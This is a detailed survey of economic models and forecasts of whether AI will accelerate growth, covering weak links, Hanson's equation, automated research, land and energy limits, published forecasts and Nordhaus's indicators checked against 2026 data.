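In the slow version of the March 2026 draft, growth in output per person rises from 2.0 percent a year in 2020 to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, output per person is 13 percent above its old trend. (Since growth rises throughout, a gain that large implies it reaches 2.5 percent closer to 2060 than to 2075.) All three assumptions about the hardest tasks give almost the same path for about 75 years, and then the paths diverge. Growth explodes if machines take over every task, but if people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

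In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop applying at some earlier date, because it leaves out limits such as land and energy.

Even in the fast version, the simulation takes nearly 40 years to reach infinity, while a simple equation with the same Φ and starting growth rate takes about 22. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links.

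The numbers have changed with each version. The January draft had only one speed, and Jones used its results in a February talk. Balsinde's summary of another February talk describes explosive growth after a 75-year delay, with infinite income in about two centuries if machines take over every task. The March draft lowered σ and added the fast version, and Jones presented newer numbers for both speeds in May.

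| Version (2026) | Slow: output per person above trend, 2040 | 2060 | 2080 | Fast: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 4% | 19% | 55% | not included |
| March | 3% | 13% | 35% | 9.6% |
| May | 4% | 15% | 38% | 13.0% |

The slow scenario hardly changed between the March and May versions, but the fast one sped up considerably. In the fast scenario, output per person in 2050 is more than 23 times its old trend in the May version, compared with about seven times in March.

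The fast version also does not fit the years since 2020. It starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020 and passes 5 percent by 2026, but American labor productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. The same path could still describe a break that starts later. If it began in 2026, for example, growth would approach 10 percent around 2046.

### Jones's case for acceleration

Jones has studied the steadiness of American growth since graduate school and still thinks AI could end it. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, sets out the cases for and against that happening. In the pessimistic case, adoption is slow and research productivity falls, so AI could be only the latest big invention that the economy needs to keep growing at 2 percent.

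In the optimistic case, AI agents that can write most software can also design better algorithms and chips, which make the agents better and cheaper. Billions of them could then do most of the research that people do at a computer. Their inventions would include better robots, which could take over physical tasks. Jones acknowledged that any of these steps could fail but saw none that had to fail.

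Part of the evidence came from Jones's own use of AI. In late 2024 Jones gave OpenAI's o1 model a problem in growth theory that had taken a couple of hours that morning, and it produced the right answer in five minutes. Jones added that the model also makes mistakes and that this first success was partly luck.

Jones found the optimistic case more persuasive over 25 years, if not over five, and described continued 2 percent growth as the worst case. Jones takes a similar view in a summer 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, arguing that weak links cause the delay because growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In the May talk, Jones predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

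In Conversable Economist (2026), Timothy Taylor drew a more cautious conclusion from the same article. He expects the effect on total growth to be modest for a decade or two, partly because some weak links are not tasks. AI cannot create land or natural resources, and organizations and governments change slowly. Both views could be right, since growth could be modest for 20 years and fast after that.

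Taylor also cites an example from the article in which AI takes over all cognitive labor and GDP rises by only 19 percent. Taylor describes that labor as half of all inputs, but the example probably refers to half of labor's two-thirds share, or a third of GDP. When σ is 0.3, the formula for infinite productivity gives a gain of 19 percent if AI takes over a third of GDP and 35 percent if it takes over half of all inputs.

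### Objections to the model

Coey objects that nothing in the January draft's model is specific to AI. A growth economist could have built it ten years earlier, and it extrapolates from more than 40 years of data in which today's AI hardly appears.

Coey's most important objection is that AI may change the research parameters λ and φ, which Jones and Tonetti take from studies of the past. AI could make existing knowledge easier to find and combine, which would raise φ, and help scientists choose better experiments, which would raise λ. As the table of Φ values shows, raising φ from −2 to −1 turns the slow version into an explosive one. The estimate of φ was already uncertain because it comes from the work by Bloom and colleagues that critics faulted for its measure of ideas.

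The model also has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task at the same rate, but Coey expects companies to concentrate their research on the weak links, where a breakthrough would be worth the most. AI research might also speed up further AI research, a feedback loop that the model cannot represent separately. These are plausible reasons for faster growth, but Coey does not estimate the size of any of these effects and acknowledges that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

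Two of Coey's other suggestions matter less. Coey proposes adding digital workers as a third input alongside people and machines, since AI can now do much of a software engineer's job. But machines in Jones and Tonetti's model already include any system that can do a task without a person. Adding digital workers would change the results only if firms could increase their number faster than other capital, or if digital workers could do tasks that the model assigns to people. Coey also suggests that better machines might make people more productive at the weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, a computer does not improve a person's work on a task that the person does alone, though it can still raise the person's wage by making the other tasks cheaper.

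The March draft appeared 18 days after Coey's post. Its fast version partly answers the complaint that the model assumes AI will resemble past automation. But it changes only how quickly machines improve as ideas accumulate. Because it keeps the same λ and φ, it doesn't address the objection about research.

### Whether AI will keep to the old pace

The forecast of slow growth depends most on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, their average rate since 1950, people would still do 1 percent of tasks in about 170 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, this would take 70 years. To get there in ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks each year. In the simulations the rate rises over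 time, which shortens the 170-year and 70-year estimates.

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor argued for something close to that ten-year pace. The blogger expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as people to arrive around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040 as a result. Once machines can do every task that growth requires, σ no longer matters. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would not show such a change even if it had begun.

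The disagreement is clearest over the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades. These include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and negotiating a delicate business deal. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth.

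The evidence for that date is indirect. The blogger cites measurements by the research group METR, which show AI completing increasingly long tasks, and assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work. METR's tasks are mostly software, where an AI can check its own work and easily try again. Rewiring a building offers neither advantage. The blogger also points to demonstrations of dexterous robots, but these do not establish that a robot is cheap and reliable enough to replace an electrician.

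The past rate of automation is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but automation could speed up. The past rate is an average over machines that engineers designed for particular tasks, and each new task usually required a new machine. A system that can learn many tasks could spread faster.

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which examines what a faster pace would mean. The working paper, from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, takes the pace of AI as an input and calculates its effects on the American economy up to 2030. It presents three scenarios and assigns them no probabilities.

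| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Similar forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Aghion and Bunel |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Studies of human-level AI |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. This happens even though the scenario includes weak links, with a σ of 0.5, and AI does no physical work. Growth can therefore be fast for a few years despite weak links if AI takes over cognitive work quickly enough. Growth this fast could not last without progress on physical tasks, because the remaining gains from cognitive work would run out.

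In all of the scenarios, faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because research also needs physical work such as experiments and because new ideas accumulate slowly. Korinek and colleagues consider this estimate a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

The median answers in a survey of 10,980 American adults correspond to the substantial scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. An economist may therefore expect very capable AI by 2030 and still forecast slow growth, because of weak links that capability alone does not remove. The Bayesian Investor blogger accepts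 that some weak links will remain after 2030, and expects energy supply to be one of them.

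## The inference that growth will jump once computing replaces labor

Other economists and many AI researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that growth stayed steady because production also needed people, whose number grows slowly. In their view, once machines can do people's work, the supply of workers can grow as fast as the supply of computers, and output can grow with it.

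### Hanson's growth equation

The economist Robin Hanson built this argument into a model that produces both the steady growth of the past and a sudden end to it. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, splits the inputs to production into labor, computers and all other capital, which includes education and training. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so each input keeps a constant share of income. World output then grows at

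*technology growth + a × labor growth + b × growth of other capital + c × growth of computers*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the income shares of labor, other capital and computers. If interest rates are steady, other capital grows as fast as output, and so does spending on computers. Because computers keep getting cheaper, their quantity grows faster than output, by the rate at which their price falls. Solving for output growth gives

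*output growth = (technology growth + a × labor growth + c × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − b − c)*

Hanson sets labor's share at 25 percent, other capital's at 50 and computers' at 2. Labor grows by 1.5 percent a year and technology by 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a fall of 34.7 percent a year in logarithms. The result is

*(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3 percent a year*

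The computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, but the economy takes 16 years to double. Falling computer prices contribute 1.4 percentage points of the economy's 4.3 percent annual growth, and they contribute the same amount every year.

Hanson then supposes that some computers can do any job a person can. Once a machine worker is as good a buy as an ordinary computer, firms start building machine workers, and the supply of labor grows as fast as the supply of computers. Labor's 25 percent share moves to the computer term, and growth becomes

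*(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ 0.23 = 45 percent a year*

The top of the fraction rises fivefold because computers now earn 27 percent of income instead of 2 percent. The bottom falls by half because slow growth in the number of people no longer limits output.

| | People's share of income | Computers' share | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only assist people | 25% | 2% | 4.3% | 16 years |
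| People keep some jobs | 5% | 22% | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job | near 0 | 27% | 45% | 18 months |

These rates are logarithmic, so 45 percent means ordinary growth of 57 percent a year. When machines can do every job, wages fall as fast as computer prices, though people who own a steady fraction of the machines still get richer. People might keep some jobs because customers value being served by a person.

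The model's match with past growth is weak evidence for it, because Hanson chose the parameters and could adjust technology growth to fit. The results are also sensitive to the parameters. If the three shares were a fifth larger, output would double in under six months. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, moving less than one percentage point of income from people to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving one full point makes growth accelerate without limit. If the economy were that close to unlimited acceleration, it would probably have reached it long ago.

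Hanson also cited an earlier projection, based on long-run trends, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, with a large margin of error. By 2026 this had not happened.

### The premises and the case for them

Hanson's predicted jump in growth depends on four premises: machines can do nearly all the work people do, computing keeps getting cheaper, firms can build as much of it as they want, and no input in fixed supply, such as land or energy, limits output.

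Trammell and Korinek find that growth rises sharply in almost every standard model once machines can replace people closely enough. In the simplest case, growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If each can build half a machine a year, and the economy devotes 40 percent of output to new machines, their number grows by 20 percent a year even without inventions. If machines also get better at building machines, growth speeds up every year.

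They add that machines could replace workers even without getting cheaper. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $1 million a year, while the average worker earns $60,000. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine will cost less than the worker after about 140 years. This makes a jump in growth likely at some point but doesn't establish when.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent. They summarize a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who argued that growth accelerated for most of history because more output supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback ended around 1900, when populations stopped growing in step with output. AI could restore it, since extra output can be used to build more machines. Davidson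 put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for output to grow by more than 30 percent a year without any technological progress:

*cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)*

where *s* is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at $15,000, using the price of AI chips and a guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The economy would then have to save at least 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have often done. In the same model, an AI worker that cost ten times as much would cut growth by four-fifths, to about 6 percent. The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, so it leaves out the robot body that physical work requires.

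Research strengthens the effect. Suppose machines do all the work and output doubles. The economy can then build twice as many machines and do twice as much research. Twice as many machines double output again, and by the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, doubling research eventually raises technology by about 25 percent. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold, more than enough to double both machines and research again. Growth accelerates even if 1 percent more machines add only 0.7 percent to output.

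Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a temporary surge in growth, even if growth later slowed. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions economists have tested.

### Physical work

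The strongest objection is that machines may not be able to do nearly all work. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones. In a numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92.

Those dates depend on world computing growing by only 22 percent a year. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has recently, machines would take over physical work after about 15 years. Bara also appears to enter an estimate of world computing per second as if it were per year, and correcting this would bring the date even closer. The example therefore does not establish a long delay, but it does show that people keep a lasting share of income if machines can never do some essential physical task.

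Even then, growth could be fast for a while. In Bara's example, physical and cognitive tasks each earn half of income, so computing that grew by 20 percent a year would add 10 percentage points to output growth. This again assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1, as Hanson does in the case where people keep a 5 percent share.

If σ is below 1, the tasks people do become weak links and output has a ceiling. By Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite productivity, if those tasks now earn 5 percent of income, the economy could expand at most 20-fold with σ at 0.5, and 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. At the 31 percent growth in Hanson's table, output would reach the first ceiling in under ten years and the second in about four, but growth would slow well before output reached either one. Weak links would therefore shorten the jump more than prevent it, provided machines took over the other tasks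 quickly.

Simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* support the same conclusion. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.6, and growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of them.

### Land and energy

Some economists expect natural resources to stop rapid growth even if machines can do every job. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that this share is not noticeably rising. When land has a fixed share, long-run growth equals technology growth divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that can't be increased. If those inputs are labor and land, which together earn about 67 percent of income, technology growth of 1 percent gives output growth of 1.5 percent. If land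 is the only such input, at 5 percent, the same technology growth gives output growth of 20 percent. Hanson's assumptions are more cautious, because the shares in his model add up to 77 percent, which leaves 23 percent for limits of this kind.

Energy is also abundant in principle. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would take more than 30 years to match that rate.

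But the resource share, though small today, will rise as machines become abundant if σ between resources and everything else is below 1. The 20-fold and 3.6-fold ceilings would then apply to land as they do to people's tasks. Power plants and grid connections could also limit growth much sooner than sunlight does, because they take years to build.

### Slower falls in computer prices

Hanson's results depend heavily on how fast computers get cheaper. The table shows what the growth equation gives when computer prices fall more slowly and the other inputs stay the same.

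| Computer prices halve every | Growth while computers only assist people | Growth when machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Replacing labor would raise growth by only about half if computing prices stopped falling, but growth would still reach double digits if they halved every ten years.

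Estimates of how fast computing on AI chips gets cheaper range from a little slower to a little faster than Hanson assumed, but chips are only part of a machine worker. Whole computers got cheaper more slowly in 2004–14, halving in price about every ten years by the official index and about every three years by a better index. Robots also need motors, joints and batteries. If half of labor's share went to robot bodies that never got cheaper, and half to computing that halved in price every two years, the equation would give growth of 26 percent.

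Firms also have to build the computers. The newsletter Import AI reports that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, a tenth of the country's GDP. Spending cannot keep growing that fast for much longer unless output also accelerates. Local opposition is another obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

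### Automated research

AI could also raise growth by doing research, starting with research on AI itself. Better AI would find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI. Economists call this loop recursive self-improvement, and several papers from 2026 are about when it would keep accelerating without more people or more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues say that this happens when

*return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1*

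They use 1 for the return to research, because both research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

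The actual figure is probably lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude models made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points on the index, or about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. At 9 percent, a year of better algorithms would not quite double research effort. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

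Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself only if two kinds of progress are fast enough. AI has to become capable of more research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to people slow the whole process. It also has to use less computing per task, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates how many times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both numbers have to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

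The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible ranges for both extend well below 1. Acceleration occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for most of the uncertainty that better data could remove. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

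Tadepalli counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, but AI companies also need computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If experiments are a weak link, additional AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

The time needed to train and test each new system also limits growth. Many models leave this time out and so predict infinite capability at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this outcome requires the time per system to shrink toward zero, and that growth can become faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. If each new system takes at least, say, a month, progress could still be extremely fast, but finite.

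For growth to jump, the gains from faster AI research would also have to spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing software whose results a computer can check, from the broad capabilities that raise GDP. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research may not transform growth unless machines also take over production. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that tasks that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

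*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result by combining two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Weak links do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

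Korinek also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, but faster research matters far less in them because they stop at 2030 and leave out some of this feedback.

Higher output can also pay for more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the subjective odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. But chip production also depends most on factories and equipment, so it needs physical automation, which remains in doubt.

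### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth and that AI's abilities are increasing extremely fast. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
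- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of shifting to goods that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

Requiring all five assumptions may make a jump in growth look less likely than it is. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only 17 percent. But they are linked, since AI that can automate research is also likely to automate other work quickly. The last assumption may not be necessary. In Hanson's model, growth reaches 45 percent while technology improves at its old pace, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's, AI workers produce 30 percent growth with no technological progress.

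The assumption about spending has better support, because it describes the Baumol effect, which has already reduced computing equipment's share of income. The assumption about buyers also raises a difficulty. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total labor income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Owners of capital would have to spend or invest nearly all of the gain. The model cannot show whether they would, because it leaves out the effect of weak demand on output.

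Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. Doubling incomes in that time requires annual growth of 4.7 percent, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent. The exercise helps catch careless forecasts, but it favors familiar outcomes, and the dispute is about whether AI will produce an unfamiliar one.

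Moll has also bet on the outcome. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above a previous peak at least a year old. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, which are fair odds if his side has a 20 percent chance of winning. The bet does not settle whether growth will reach 10 percent.

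### Current forecasts

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios show how much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about AI itself. "Affected" tasks are those AI does alone or helps a person do.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks affected | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 15.4% |

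According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some economists who reviewed the model regarded that scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

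Moll and Imas collect several higher forecasts from people who work on AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret that as 100 percent a year, but Douglas gave no interval, and two doublings in a decade would require growth of only 15 percent a year. Tom Cunningham's collection *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) also includes a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth reaches 18 percent if AI automates all work within 20 years.

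| Source | Growth per year | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 2030 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | No date given |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | Full automation within 20 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | Coming decade |
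| Hanson | 45% | Once machines can do every job |

Only some of these figures are predictions. Korinek and colleagues offer scenarios, and Hanson's figure depends on a condition that nobody has met. Moll and Imas describe theirs as a baseline and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their view is therefore compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth by the end of the century. The sharpest disagreement is about the 2030s, when Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect machines to take over most work much faster than Moll and Imas do.

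## Signs that computing is starting to speed up growth

Forecasts of growth in the 2030s range from under 3 percent a year to more than 30 percent. If growth were accelerating toward the high end, other statistics should change before growth does, because firms would first have to shift much of their production to computers. In 2015 Nordhaus used this idea to design six tests of whether an acceleration was coming.

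The tests come from Nordhaus's simulation of an economy whose elasticity of substitution (σ) is above 1. In that simulation, growth takes off only once capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent.

### The six tests

The 2015 results in the table come from a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The last column comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which lists the tests as Nordhaus published them in 2021. All the data are from the United States.

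| What should happen | Why | Result in 2015 | Kept in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | Fast-improving machines do more of the work | No, growth had slowed | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Firms replace workers with computers | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster | Computers become a larger part of them | No, most prices fell slowly | No |
| Capital grows faster than output | Firms accumulate cheap computers | No, the ratio drifted down | Yes |
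| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Firms buy computers instead of other equipment | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | Labor becomes scarce relative to machines | No, growth had slowed | No |

Even the two positive results suggested that an acceleration was far away. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. Nordhaus calculated that at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

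The dates are much weaker evidence than the signs. Extending a slow trend in a straight line assumes that nothing will speed it up, which is the point in question. One participant in the forum discussion thought Nordhaus had relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data, but still expected slow growth to persist for a while because periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to last.

The later versions replace the tests of capital prices and wages with tests of whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is above 1 and whether official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity. In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus judged the evidence on σ ambiguous and found no sign of hidden productivity growth, so the count of positive results stayed at two out of six. In his 2021 article, he tentatively concluded that the acceleration was not near and offered the tests as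 early warning signs.

Wages are a doubtful test of whether computing is speeding up growth because they could rise or fall. The 2017 draft includes a case in which computers can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall as fast as computer prices, while skilled wages rise sharply.

### Why income shares are harder to mismeasure

The two share tests compare one dollar amount with another, so they depend little on price indexes. Suppose a firm pays $60 to its workers and $40 to the owners of its equipment. If statisticians overstate inflation by one percentage point, they understate growth in the firm's real output and real wages by the same amount, but capital's share is still 40 percent.

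Errors in computer prices can be much larger. If a firm spent the same sum on computers every year from 2004 to 2014, the official price index would show it buying about twice as much in 2014 as in 2004. The better index built by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf would show it buying about eight times as much. The error in the official index would carry over into the ratio of capital to output.

Information capital's share of all capital is a little more sensitive to errors in price indexes than the income share, because statisticians use those indexes to estimate what old machines would cost today. Most computers last only a few years, so the errors have little time to build up.

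The shares have other weaknesses. Capital's share is usually measured as whatever is left after workers' pay, so it includes monopoly profits and some of the earnings of people who run their own businesses. When σ is below 1, a shortage can also raise computing's share, because buyers spend more in total on an input as its price rises. A rise in computing's share is therefore a sign of the process Nordhaus described only if computing is also getting cheaper.

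### The shares in 2026

Capital's share has kept rising. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.0 percent is roughly equivalent to Nordhaus's measure of capital's share. If it rose by the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus projected, it would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, close to his original date of 2100.

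The rise began long before generative AI, and Nordhaus did not think economists understood its cause. Some had attributed it to housing or measurement errors. The nonfarm business sector excludes owner-occupied homes, which partly rules out the housing explanation.

The Stanford lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates its indicators every month. As of July 1, 2026, it rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. One of the mild ones was information processing equipment's share of all business equipment, which had recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. Overall, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

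The lab can rate an indicator as strong evidence even if the indicator only continued an old upward trend without speeding up. For each indicator, the lab simulates the series fluctuating around its 2010 level, and rates the evidence as strong if recent values are higher than 95 percent of the simulations. The lab chose this method because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would have rated mild or strong by chance.

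Wage growth has not sped up. Hourly pay after inflation rose by 2.2 percent in 2024, 1.4 percent in 2025 and 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Productivity grew about twice as fast as pay over that year.

### Prices and the stock of capital

Computing equipment prices have risen lately, which is the wrong direction for Nordhaus's original test. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, reports that memory chips and other data center supplies have become more expensive. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

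Prices have risen because the AI boom has pushed demand beyond what chip factories can make, so higher prices do not mean that the technology has stopped improving. The price test can therefore fail in the early years of an acceleration, when firms are competing for the same equipment. Software has a different problem, since statisticians may not fully adjust its price for new AI features.

The ratio of capital to output is also hard to interpret. Nordhaus found that it had fallen slowly since 1960 and then almost leveled off, though information capital had grown modestly relative to output. The Stanford lab left this test out because the ratio could move in either direction. It might rise at first, as firms build a lot of equipment before automation raises output much, and fall later, as each machine produces more. The ratio can also fall in Nordhaus's equations. Once capital earns nearly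 all income, output is proportional to the stock of capital multiplied by its efficiency, so each dollar of output needs less capital as efficiency improves.

### Spending on data centers

Building data centers raises GDP even if nobody ever uses them productively, so economists have to separate the construction boom from productivity gains. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) do this in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* by distinguishing investment from production in the national accounts.

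Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion spends $10 billion on data centers in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $20 billion in the third. The spending adds one percentage point to growth in the second year and nothing in the third. If it drops back to $10 billion in the fourth year, it subtracts about a point. Imported equipment adds nothing, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

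American spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much the boom had added to GDP by the third quarter of 2026, when this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its 2015–22 trend. He assumed that three quarters of the additional spending went to imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for American producers. The model's estimate of the total effect on GDP was also about 0.3 percent.

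The rise in AI companies' share prices made some households richer, and they spent more. Including that effect, GDP was 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without the AI boom. That is roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year since the boom began in mid-2024.

Earlier estimates were much higher. Furman calculated that data centers and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure did not subtract imports. He also told Fortune (2025) that, without the boom, growth in other sectors might have made up very roughly half of its contribution.

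Private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, spending on new factories fell by 22 percent, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 percent each. Higher interest rates probably explain some of the decline, since the economy was already close to full employment when the boom began, and the Federal Reserve keeps rates higher when demand threatens to raise inflation. In the tests, information capital's share of all capital can therefore rise partly because firms are investing less in everything else.

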